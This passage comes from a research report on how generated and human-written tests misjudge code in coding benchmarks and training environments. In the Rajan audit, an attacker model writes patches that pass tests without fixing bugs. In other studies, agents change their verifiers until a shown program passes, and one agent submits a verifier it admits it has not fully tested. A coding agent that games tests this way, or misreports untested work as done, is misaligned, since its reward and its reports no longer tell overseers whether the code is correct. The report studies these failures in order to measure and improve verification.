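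Later development rarely corrected these tests. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test forward through the project's later pull requests, and 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. Most of the others no longer did because someone had rewritten the faulty code.

Part of the imbalance comes from the rule that a test must pass on the code the model sees, which makes a test that reveals a fault look like a broken test. The table includes a few fault-revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after the last turn. An ordinary generator would discard them. The filters in AceCoder and Envs-FORGE work similarly, so they also favor tests that agree with a program that may be wrong.

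The exact rates may not carry over to training data, because the faults were artificial and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Every program in the experiment also had a fault, whereas most reference programs are presumably correct, so the percentages don't measure how often a training set contains such tests.

### Faulty checking scripts

A checking script can give the wrong result even when the expected output is right, as TACO's text comparison did over the number of decimals. A script can also be too lenient. If the customer test stores the correct order but its script sorts both lists by name before comparing them, any order will pass, including the text order the test was meant to catch.

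There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The nearest figure is in the last row of the table, which shows that 16% to 37% of tests failed on both the faulty and the correct code. Only about 5% of these 4,763 tests failed to load; the rest ran and failed. But this category includes faulty scripts and mistaken assumptions about the software environment as well as wrong expected values. It also includes tests that an ordinary generator would have discarded.

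Scripts that reject everything are also the easiest to find, because they reject the reference solution too. Running the reference solution would not expose the script that sorts both lists, because that script accepts the correct order along with every wrong one.

### From one output to a whole suite

A small error rate per output can spoil a large share of test suites, because agents often have to pass every test to earn a reward. Suppose each expected output has a 0.98 chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 outputs in a suite are right is

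0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If each expected output were right 98% of the time and errors were independent, about a third of 20-test suites would contain at least one wrong output, and a fully correct program would normally fail them. With 100 tests per suite, only 13% of suites would be free of errors. To keep 95% of 20-test suites free of errors, each output would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

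In practice, however, errors cluster within suites. If a model misreads a rule, every test that depends on the rule can be wrong. If it copies a bug, the bug can affect every test that reaches the faulty line. Some tasks are also harder than others. Clustering leaves more suites free of errors but puts more errors in the rest. For example, if 2% of the expected outputs are wrong across 1,000 suites of 20 tests, there are 400 errors. These would affect about 330 suites if they were independent, but only 20 if they clustered completely, and every expected output in those 20 would be wrong.

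In the Nexus results, wrong outputs are clearly clustered in certain test suites. On HumanEval, GPT-4.1-mini with Nexus got 93.7% of individual outputs right. If the errors were independent, about 27% of problems would have had all 20 outputs right, but 65.9% did. The remaining suites averaged nearly four wrong outputs each. On LiveCodeBench, independent errors would have produced a fully correct suite for fewer than one problem in 80,000, but 16.8% of problems had one. The other suites had about ten wrong outputs out of 20.

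Clustering also affects how much partial credit can help. Under partial credit, the reward is the share of tests that the code passes. If one expected output in 20 is wrong, a correct program still earns 0.95 and will usually score higher than the other attempts at the same task. With an all-or-nothing reward, the correct program would earn 0, and if every other attempt did too, the agent would learn nothing from the task. But partial credit can also give a program with a real bug that fails one sound test the same 0.95 as the correct program.

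Partial credit helps much less when many tests share the same error. If the customer suite has 20 tests and 12 of them wrongly expect dates to be sorted as text instead of in calendar order, a correct program gets a reward of 0.40 and a program that sorts the dates as text gets 1.

### Generated suites on real repositories

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated whole test suites written by models from 2026. The researchers collected 619 software tasks and 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for them, then labelled each patch correct or incorrect by running the task's official tests. Each task had about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches. For each task, an agent had to write a test suite that failed on the buggy code, passed on the reference solution, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one.

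The best of the 12 agent configurations, which used GPT-5.6-sol, met all three conditions on 57 of the 619 tasks (9.21%). Its lead over the two Claude models in the table was not statistically significant.

| Model | Separates the buggy code from the reference | Incorrect patches rejected, on average | Correct patches accepted, on average | Meets all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
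| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The 9.21% figure is low partly because one wrong verdict on any of some 130 patches fails the task, and partly because Lu and colleagues removed the tasks that models consistently found easy. Even on average, a less strict measure, the suites from GPT-5.6-sol rejected about half of the correct patches, which in training would mean no reward for good code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the generated tests in an older experiment with the benchmark SWT-Bench also rejected many correct fixes. They accepted only 20% of all the correct fixes, and 47.8% of the fixes they accepted were correct.

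Models can learn to write better suites. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of test writing, chosen by how well the suites separated correct from incorrect patches. The share of tasks on which the model met all three conditions rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and its bug-fixing score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. With half as much test-writing data, the model met all three conditions on 3.2% of tasks, compared with 2.3% when examples were chosen only by whether the suite separated the buggy code from the reference solution.

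Not every wrong verdict in SWEPatchTest is an oracle error. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start if a setting called default_bind listed more than one address. The test suite generated by GPT-5.6-sol failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference solution, but it rejected a correct patch because it required an error when the setting was empty. It also accepted a patch that the official tests had labelled incorrect, because it didn't check the order of the addresses and those tests do. The bug report mentions neither an empty setting nor the order of the addresses, so the generated suite added a requirement of its own, and the official tests may have too.

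## Tests that demand what the task never asked for

The suite for the Caddy bug failed a correct patch because it required an error that the bug report never mentioned. Requirements like this often come from an implementation. A program has to do something even in situations the task leaves open, and tests derived from the program require those choices along with the behaviour the task specifies. This is how the test in the customer example came to require Chloe and Dev in a fixed order.

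Checks such as the fail-before, pass-after rule can't find tests that demand behavior the task didn't specify. That requires a second correct program that behaves differently where the task leaves room, and most pipelines don't have one.

### Names, spaces and spelling mistakes

One common unstated requirement is a specific function name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make class diagrams show the types a programmer has declared. The developer who fixed the bug added a helper function called get_annotation, and the new tests import it by name. That name isn't in the bug report, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails with an import error before any test of the diagrams can run.

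Tests that require exact text cause similar trouble. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests whose expected output includes typos from the original code, so an agent that spells the words correctly fails. In an OpenLibrary task reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two. This is an oracle error as well, since the test contradicts the task. Checking the text of error messages is riskier still because requests rarely specify their wording. *Veritas*, a system for generating verifiers (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), therefore instructs the model to check an error's type rather than its exact message.

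Sometimes the tests require a whole feature that the task leaves out. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate problems with a function called nthroot_mod. The benchmark task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE*, the person who writes a pull request's tests already has the fix. The tests only need to show that this fix works and catch later changes that break it. Calling get_annotation by name is reasonable for that purpose, but it becomes a fault when someone reuses the test to judge programs written by people or agents who have never seen the fix.

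An agent can still pass by guessing the missing detail or remembering it. One Django task in SWE-bench Verified needs a new parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter appeared around version 4.1. This was one of 31 tasks that the model solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Such passes inflate benchmark scores. If the same test were used in training, it would reward the agent for reproducing the original developer's choice and give nothing to an agent that solved the problem differently.

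### Checks that follow the code they were shown

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents write checks that are too strict. It uses several programs for each requirement instead of a single reference. The benchmark is built from 30 features in 13 open-source Python projects, and each feature has a written specification, a reference solution and tests. Claude Opus 5 split the specifications into single requirements that a program could break without breaking any of the others. After filtering, 291 requirements remained, and each became a task.

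For every requirement, they built a program that violates it:

1. Claude Opus 5 alters the reference solution so that it breaks the chosen requirement and keeps the rest. It also writes inputs that reveal the difference.
2. The pipeline runs the feature's existing tests and keeps the altered program only if it passes, so the fault is always one that those tests miss.
3. The pipeline runs the revealing inputs on both versions and keeps the altered program only if the results differ.
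4. GPT-5.6-sol judges three times whether the difference really violates the requirement, and whether all the other requirements still hold. The majority decides.

The valid alternatives reuse the same altered programs. Suppose one requirement is to sort customers by date and another is to return every customer. A program that silently drops customers without a date violates the second requirement but still satisfies the first, so a check for sorting alone should accept it. Zhong and colleagues used alternatives that changed code near the requirement being tested. Two of them reviewed 50 of the final tasks by hand and confirmed the pipeline's labels on 98%.

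The agent being evaluated receives the requirement, the project and a reference solution. It is told to treat the requirement as the standard, and it doesn't know whether the reference meets it. It then writes a verifier in two parts, one that generates inputs and one that checks the behaviour on any input. In one task, a function in the astronomy library Astropy must raise a TypeError for any value that is not None, a string or a Cosmology object. The version that violates this requirement also accepts numbers. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a good verifier for this task, which requires a TypeError for the forbidden values and accepts any behaviour for the permitted ones, because the requirement doesn't cover them.

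A verifier counts as faithful if it rejects the violating program and accepts both the reference and the valid alternatives. The percentages below are shares of the 291 tasks.

| Model | Rejects the violating program | Rejects at least one valid program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
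| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol and GLM-5.3 are about equally faithful, but an evaluation that counted only detected faults would put GPT-5.6-sol ahead by nearly eight points. Its rate of rejecting valid programs was also nearly eight points higher. Such rejections made up 42% to 60% of each agent's failures. Raising the limit from 30 to 80 model calls barely changed the faithfulness of the two proprietary models.

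Some of these false alarms involve valid alternatives, each of which fails some other requirement, so a verifier for the whole feature would be right to reject it. Rejections of the reference solution better indicate how much good code would lose its reward. On a subset of 100 tasks, the four agents' verifiers rejected the reference on 0% to 15% of them. These rates are probably a lower bound, since the agents could see the reference and adjust their checks until it passed.

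Zhong and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the same 100 tasks. The only change was that they showed the agents the violating program as the reference and hid the correct one. Faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points, whereas agents working from the requirement would have written much the same checks as before.

| Model | Rejects the violating program | Rejects the correct reference | Faithful |
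|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

When Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 wrote checks that rejected the program they had been shown, they nearly always concluded that the checks were wrong and changed them, so they often accepted the violation. In the same situation, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always concluded that the program was wrong. They caught most violations, but their checks also rejected the correct program because they included requirements that were not in the specification.

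The worst outcome is a verifier that accepts the violating program and rejects the correct one. Claude Opus 5 produced such verifiers on at least 19 of the 100 tasks, because its verifiers rejected the correct program on 31 tasks and could have rejected both programs on at most 12 of those. Agents that copy bugs from code into expected outputs make the same mistake, but the agents here had a written requirement and an explicit instruction to follow it.

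### Verifiers that reject everything

Agents that write verifiers without a reference solution can't copy its incidental details, but they can still invent requirements. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the instruction and working environment that a person solving the task would get, and had them write a verifier. All 222 tasks in the benchmark passed a six-check audit of their original verifiers. In 95 tasks, the verifier checks which functions an agent called and with what arguments. In 80, it checks the agent's interactions or their effect on a simulated service, such as a shop's order database. The other 47 are bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

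Yin and colleagues tested the generated verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions. The 1,566 valid solutions include one reference solution per task and 1,344 variants that differ in format, method or order of steps. The other 3,427 are invalid, ranging from unfinished work to deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

For all 19 models, the verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3% rejected) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2% accepted). These rates are averages that weight every task equally, and a missing or unreadable verdict counts as wrong.

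| Model | Valid accepted, all 222 tasks | Invalid rejected, all 222 tasks | Valid accepted, 47 code tasks | Invalid rejected, 47 code tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 6.4% | 88.0% |

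The average acceptance rate across all the models was 79.2% for function calls, 40.2% for code and 27.7% for the simulated services. The best models were well above average on code, but even their verifiers rejected about a fifth of the valid patches.

Most of the false rejections behind these averages come from verifiers that reject every solution, valid or not, so the averages don't show that a typical verifier is somewhat too strict. In the task-by-task records of nine models, such verifiers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. They also inflate the figures in the rejection column, because they reject 100% of invalid solutions.

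In a separate batch of 222 verifiers that GPT-6-astra wrote at low reasoning effort, 75 rejected every solution and accounted for 551 of the 587 false rejections. The whole batch accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones. Without those 75 tasks, the figures work out to about 97% and 92%, so the remaining verifiers were slightly better at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones.

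Some of these verifiers reject everything because of an invented requirement, and others because of an ordinary programming error. For instance, a verifier may hit an internal error, catch it and report a fail. The totals don't separate the two causes, so the false rejections can't all be attributed to invented requirements.

*Veritas* reports a similar imbalance. With one model, GLM-5.2, in several agent tools, the verifiers that Zhang and colleagues collected erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. The two papers share three authors, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

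### Why the agents' own tests missed the fault

The agents in VerifierBench could test their verifiers before submitting them, by writing sample solutions and seeing which passed. To find out why this testing failed, Yin and colleagues read the code and working records of 16 faulty GPT-6-astra verifiers, covering 12 tasks. They chose cases that would explain the failures, so the numbers don't show how common each cause is.

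Eight of these verifiers had each accepted a valid solution in a test, but the invented rule happened to allow that solution. One of the eight, written for a bug in how Django refers to database models, rejected any patch that changed a file named \_\_init\_\_.py. The task contains no such rule, and some of Django's ordinary source files have that name, including the one that the reference solution repairs. The agent tested its verifier with a different repair, in query.py. It fixed several technical problems until the verifier accepted the good sample and rejected the bad one, and then submitted it. The submitted verifier rejected all four valid patches in the hidden set.

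To expose the rule, the agent needed a correct patch that broke it, but the agent was unlikely to write one while it believed the rule was part of the task. More samples in query.py would not have helped. Nor would more bad samples, because a bad patch to \_\_init\_\_.py should fail anyway, even though here it fails for the wrong reason. Three other GPT-6-astra verifiers for the same bug had no such rule. They accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones, so the rule added no protection against the tested errors.

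The other eight verifiers rejected every valid sample. In one banking task, the agent's list of legitimate operations left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes. Its sample solution didn't use that query but still failed, because the agent had used up its 20 program runs and could not replay the steps. The agent acknowledged that its testing was incomplete but submitted the verifier, which rejected all nine valid solutions.

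Higher reasoning effort made this shortage worse. At low effort, GPT-6-astra exceeded its allowance on 4 of the 127 tasks that involve running code or a service. At high effort, it did so on 77, while its overall score barely changed. In a different agent tool, the count rose from 21 to 98. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some runs for testing the finished verifier but did not try this.

The choice of agent tool also affected strictness. Some verifiers that GPT-5.5 wrote in OpenAI's Codex tool required a patch to contain particular text or make the repair in a particular place, and rejected valid fixes without testing how the patched code behaved.

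### Tests written by people

Human-written tests also reject correct code, which is why OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, it had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and it drew the 500 Verified tasks from those that passed. In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

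OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

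The benchmarks are much smaller than the datasets that developers train models on. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 training tasks from three public datasets, using an agent that could run code and try alternative patches.

| Tasks | What the percentage counts | Percentage of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SWE-bench | Tests that could reject valid solutions | 1,699 screened tasks | 61.1% |
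| SWE-bench Verified | Tests that enforce details of the implementation | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 35.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests for functionality missing from the description | The same 138 tasks | 18.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Broken tasks of any kind, according to the researcher and agents | 731 public tasks | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Broken tasks of any kind, according to the engineers | 731 public tasks | 34.1% |
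| Training tasks in *Arctic-SWE* | Tests for behaviour missing from the description, in tasks worth repairing | 17,861 runnable tasks | 6.9% |

The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is a share of the audited tasks, not of the whole benchmark. The two kinds of excessive strictness affect 75 of those tasks, or 15% of all 500. The true share could be higher because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and a model that remembers the original fix can pass an overly strict test every time.

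"Broken" tasks in SWE-Bench Pro include those with misleading descriptions or tests so weak that incomplete work passes, as well as those with overly strict tests. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem on 9.4% of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Excluding those tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark is still broken in each review, mostly because the tests are too strict or the descriptions lack detail.

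The figure for training tasks is low because it counts only tasks that Liu and colleagues could repair by rewriting the description. They discarded another 4,028 (22.6%) whose tests were too restrictive or checked something else entirely.

These results don't show whether people or models write stricter tests, because SpecGuardBench counts single requirements, VerifierBench counts individual solutions, and the audits count whole tasks, some of them chosen because models kept failing. But a developer can't avoid the problem just by replacing generated tests with the ones from a pull request.

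### Is a strict test the safe choice?

One could defend strict tests by arguing that a false rejection only wastes an attempt, while a false pass rewards bad code. If the tests are strict enough, code that passes should at least be correct.

When no solution passes, the rollouts all earn 0, so the model learns nothing from the task, and the developer loses only the task and the computing time. The loss can still be large, as a third of the verifiers in the GPT-6-astra batch rejected everything. These tasks may also look valuable because they seem hard. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the Qwen team tested one of its own models and found far more poor-quality tasks among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved.

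A test that demands more than the task specifies can pass some correct solutions and fail others. Suppose that six of eight rollouts are correct on the customer task, which doesn't specify an order for ties. Three sort the records in Python, which keeps tied customers in input order, and three use a database query that returns them in another order. The other two crash. If the test requires the tied customers in input order ("Chloe, Dev"), only the Python versions pass, and the average reward is 0.375. The correct database versions get the same zero reward as the crashes, 0.375 below average. Training makes all five less likely, so the model learns to avoid database queries even though they solved the task correctly.

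In the get_annotation example, a solution passes only if it reproduces a name from the original fix. The reward then favours guessing or recalling the developer's code over working out what the user needs. If the reference is also wrong, a strict test can reward incorrect programs and penalise correct ones. This would have happened on the 19 or more tasks where Claude Opus 5's verifier accepted the violating program and rejected the correct one.

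A test that is strict about one detail can still be lax about others. The SpecGuardBench figures imply that, even with a correct reference, an agent's verifier both rejected a valid program and missed the violation on 3% to 6% of tasks. The Caddy suite also made both errors.

Tests can fairly enforce some requirements that the task description doesn't state. If every other function in a project returns dates in one format, a new function should too, and an agent can find that out by reading the code. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project so that they could distinguish details settled by the surrounding code from those nobody could infer. Company policy can also require things the request doesn't mention, such as a customer-service agent getting confirmation before it issues a refund. Neither the surrounding code nor a policy required the name get_annotation, but adding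 one sentence to the task would make the same test fair.

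## Tests that let wrong code pass

False passes, like the one for the program that drops customers without a signup date, are harder to notice than false rejections. An overly strict test may reject the reference solution, which reveals the error, but an overly lenient test accepts it.

### Inputs that miss the fault

Many incorrect programs give the correct output on most inputs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) describes one that looks for repeated pieces of text and handles the first letter in a separate loop. The loop finds a repeat but doesn't record its length, so for the text "aa" the program prints 0 instead of 1. The contest site AtCoder accepted this program, so its official tests evidently contain no text that exposes the mistake.

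He and colleagues measured how often test suites miss such programs when they compared HardTests with two older datasets, TACO and CodeContests. They collected ten programs per problem from each of three language models on 1,253 contest problems, and ten per problem from people on another 800. The official verdicts of the contest sites served as the truth. They reported two measures:

- precision = correct programs that pass ÷ all programs that pass
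- recall = correct programs that pass ÷ all correct programs

In training, precision is the share of rewards that go to correct code. At 60% precision, four out of ten rewards go to wrong code. Recall falls when the tests reject correct code.

| Programs written by | Test suite | Precision | Recall | Precision on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% |
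| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 87.8% | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 84.7% | 89.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 93.2% | 96.5% | 82.4% |
| People | TACO | 81.5% | 80.8% | 62.2% |
| People | CodeContests | 77.9% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
| People | HardTests | 79.1% | 93.0% | 64.2% |

Precision depends on the programs as well as the tests. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. If 80 of 100 programs are correct, 82 pass and precision is 98%. If only 10 are correct, 19 pass and precision is 53%, although the tests are the same. This partly explains why precision is so low for the small Qwen model on the hardest problems, which it rarely solves. With the same tests, a weak agent on hard tasks will therefore get a larger share of its rewards for wrong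 code than a strong agent will.

Precision depended heavily on the type of test input. On the Qwen-7B programs, it was 42.4% with only the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 64.7% after adding inputs from the random and answer-type generators, and 79.2% after also adding the adversarial inputs. Recall hardly changed, so the extra inputs caught more wrong programs without rejecting many more correct ones.

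On human-written programs, however, HardTests had slightly lower average precision than TACO. He et al. point out that HardTests' larger inputs are especially good at catching slow programs, which make up 30.0% of the wrong programs written by models but only 14.9% of those written by people. Another possible reason is that model-written tests concentrate on the mistakes models make and miss more of the mistakes people make, as *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) argues.

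Adding more inputs of the same kind helps only a little. Xie and colleagues collected 596 model-written programs that passed the sample tests in the statements of 41 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces. At least 63 were wrong. On average, ten random inputs per problem caught 32% of the 63, and fifty caught 45%. Fifty inputs from a coding agent, which could combine edge cases, extreme structures and random generators, caught 95%. The 63 include only programs that at least one method caught, so these percentages are useful only for comparing methods.

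### Wrong programs that AtCoder accepted

The official verdicts that He and colleagues used as ground truth also include false passes. Xie and colleagues audited AtCoder's official tests on 106 problems of medium difficulty. They gave a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4) each problem statement and one accepted solution, and the agent wrote up to 50 inputs per problem. It had no access to the official tests or the programs under audit. Xie and colleagues then ran 20,375 accepted C++ submissions on these inputs, taking the first 200 for each problem, or all of them if there were fewer.

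A correct program can fail a test if the input breaks the problem's rules or the expected output is wrong. To guard against this, Xie and colleagues took the expected output from a majority of eight accepted human solutions. Each input had to pass a validator that a model wrote from the problem statement alone. They then compared every flagged program with a sample of 80 accepted submissions and withdrew the flag if most of the submissions agreed with the program.

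The vote removed 125 of 729 flags, 123 of them on a single problem where the eight reference solutions were in the minority. Another 15 flags came from harmless rounding differences. That left 589 submissions, or 2.9%, of which 545 print a wrong answer and 44 crash. To check these results, a model wrote new solutions without seeing the expected outputs, and the solutions contradicted none of them.

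The 2.9% is a minimum for this sample, because it excludes programs that are only too slow and because 50 inputs can't expose every bug. When four other agents also wrote inputs, the number of submissions found to be wrong rose to 906, or 4.4%. One of the researchers checked 203 of these by hand and overturned none. Neither percentage is a rate for AtCoder as a whole, because the sample covers only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to these problems. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) describes an earlier study that found wrong programs among accepted AtCoder solutions by adding random tests.

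The 589 wrong submissions are spread over 74 of the 106 problems, so 70% of the suites had accepted at least one wrong program, although fewer than 3% of the accepted programs were demonstrably wrong. These suites are strong. On programs that AtCoder had rejected, they caught slightly more of the wrong answers and crashes than the agent's inputs did, and far more than random inputs did.

### Tests that run the code but check little

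A test can reach a fault and still pass if it doesn't check the result properly. Suppose a test includes a customer without a signup date but asserts only that the function returns a list. A program that wrongly drops this customer will pass.

Coding agents write many tests that can let wrong code pass. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 test-file patches from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Each patch contains all of a pull request's changes to one test file. In 80.2% of the patches, a script found no assertions or only weak ones in the added lines. Weak assertions check that a result exists, that some condition is true, that the code called a particular function, or that the output matches a stored snapshot. Strong ones compare values or check for particular errors, types or contents.

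The 80.2% probably overstates how many test files are weak, because many patches edit files that already contain other assertions. Among new files, where the patch is the whole file, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, which date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may do better.

The script also classifies assertions by their form. It would count a test that asserts `is_sorted(result)` as weak, even though this rules out most wrong orders. It would count an equality check as strong even if it compares the wrong thing. Banik and colleagues didn't run the tests on wrong programs, so their figures don't give a false-pass rate. Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring one by running a dummy program on ProgramBench's tests. It passed far fewer of them once a linter had flagged the uninformative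 assertions.

Other tests are strict but cover the wrong part of the change. A pull request may fix a reported bug and include unrelated work, and its tests may cover only the unrelated work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found two such tasks among 384 rewarded attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a public training set from Nvidia. In both, a patch could leave the reported bug unfixed and still earn the full reward.

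A verifier that compares numerical results with a reference answer needs a tolerance, since two correct methods seldom agree to the last decimal, but the tolerance may be too loose. Rajan tested for this on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing. He corrupted the reference solution's outputs in known ways, such as scaling them, adding noise or shuffling the rows, and ran the results through each task's verifier.

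For 35 of the tasks, the verifier accepted no clearly wrong output. Four verifiers accepted errors larger than their stated precision, including one that passed a map with every value multiplied by 1.34. The last checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables that omitted the locations of the optimum. Rajan could repair four of these five verifiers without rejecting the reference output. A specialist needs to decide how much error the map verifier should accept, because the usual methods for that problem underestimate the true values.

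### Running a patch beside the developers' fix

For contest problems with a single correct answer, any difference from that answer is an error. Bug fixes in real projects are harder to judge because the task leaves many details open. Researchers use differential testing to find the patches that need a closer look. They run the patched program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compare the results.

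In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches from three coding tools, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. These tests come only from the files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, an average of 7.8% of each tool's patches failed at least one test that the developers' fix passes.

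They then built a tool, PatchDiff, to look for differences that no existing test covers. GPT-4o-mini reads both patches and the surrounding code, then writes tests that should pass on one version and fail on the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude unstable results. It found a difference for 29.6% of the patches.

One of these patches was for a bug in SymPy. When a setting called evaluate was off, SymPy rejected points with ordinary coordinates and reported that the coordinates were imaginary. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which stopped the false error but also let in points with imaginary coordinates, a case that no official test covered.

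Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51 (66.2%). In one undecided case, the task was to fix a crash when the plotting library Matplotlib saves a figure to a file. The tool's patch discards the figure's drawing surface on saving and leaves it empty on reloading, while the developers' fix makes it available again. The bug report doesn't specify which behavior a user should expect.

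Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of the accepted patches were wrong. They applied the share of wrong patches in the sample to all the differing patches, then added those that had failed only the developers' own tests. Counting these wrong patches as correct overstates the tools' success rates by 6.2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 6.4 according to its body. The estimate treats undecided patches as correct, so it would rise if some of them turned out to be wrong. The tools date from around 2024, and current agents may make different mistakes.

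### How much an attacker can get past the tests

Wang and colleagues studied patches from tools meant to fix the bug. Rajan examined which patches could pass the tests when a model was trying not to fix it. The November 2026 version of his audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

1. An attacker model receives the bug report, the tests that the fix has to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, with an instruction not to reproduce it. The model proposes up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the problem.
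2. The patches that the model itself rates as likely to work run against the task's tests.
3. A text comparison removes any passing patch that is identical to the gold patch apart from trivial changes, such as spacing or comments.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 writes a probe for the remaining patches, a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marks which of these inputs the bug report describes.
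5. The probe runs twice on the gold patch, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once on each remaining patch.

Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the gold patch.

| Attacker model | Tasks with a differing patch | Tasks where it differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
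| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Without steps 3 to 5, the figure for Sonnet 4 would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks the only patches that passed were equivalent to the gold patch. This happened much more often when Sonnet 5.5 wasn't shown what to avoid, with 28 of its 91 passing patches matching the gold patch. If a bug needs only a one-line fix, the easiest way to pass the tests may be to fix it, whatever the instructions. The model may also have memorized some of the fixes, which are public.

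The rise from 22.4% to 57.8% comes from a stronger attacker, since the tasks and their tests stayed the same. A hackability rate therefore means little unless the attacker is named. The third row is closer to training, where an agent doesn't see the gold patch, but even this attacker was given the tests and told to avoid a real fix. The sample is also narrow, since all 49 tasks come from two projects, Astropy and Django.

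Rajan also checked whether ordinary coding agents do better on the hackable tasks. Across 134 public SWE-bench submissions, agents scored 28.6 percentage points higher on them than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass at all, so it doesn't measure how much weak tests inflate scores. The 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run are all among the 32 on which it got any patch to pass, and the gap for those 32 is almost the same (27.1 points). When Rajan pooled three attacker runs and compared hackable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass, a smaller effect remained (p = 0.014).

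### Wrong fixes in training data

To study what the tests had already rewarded, rather than what an attack could get past them, Rajan used SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working projects. Its developers released the 5,016 agent attempts they used to fine-tune a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each attempt was included because its patch had passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward even though the training was not reinforcement learning.

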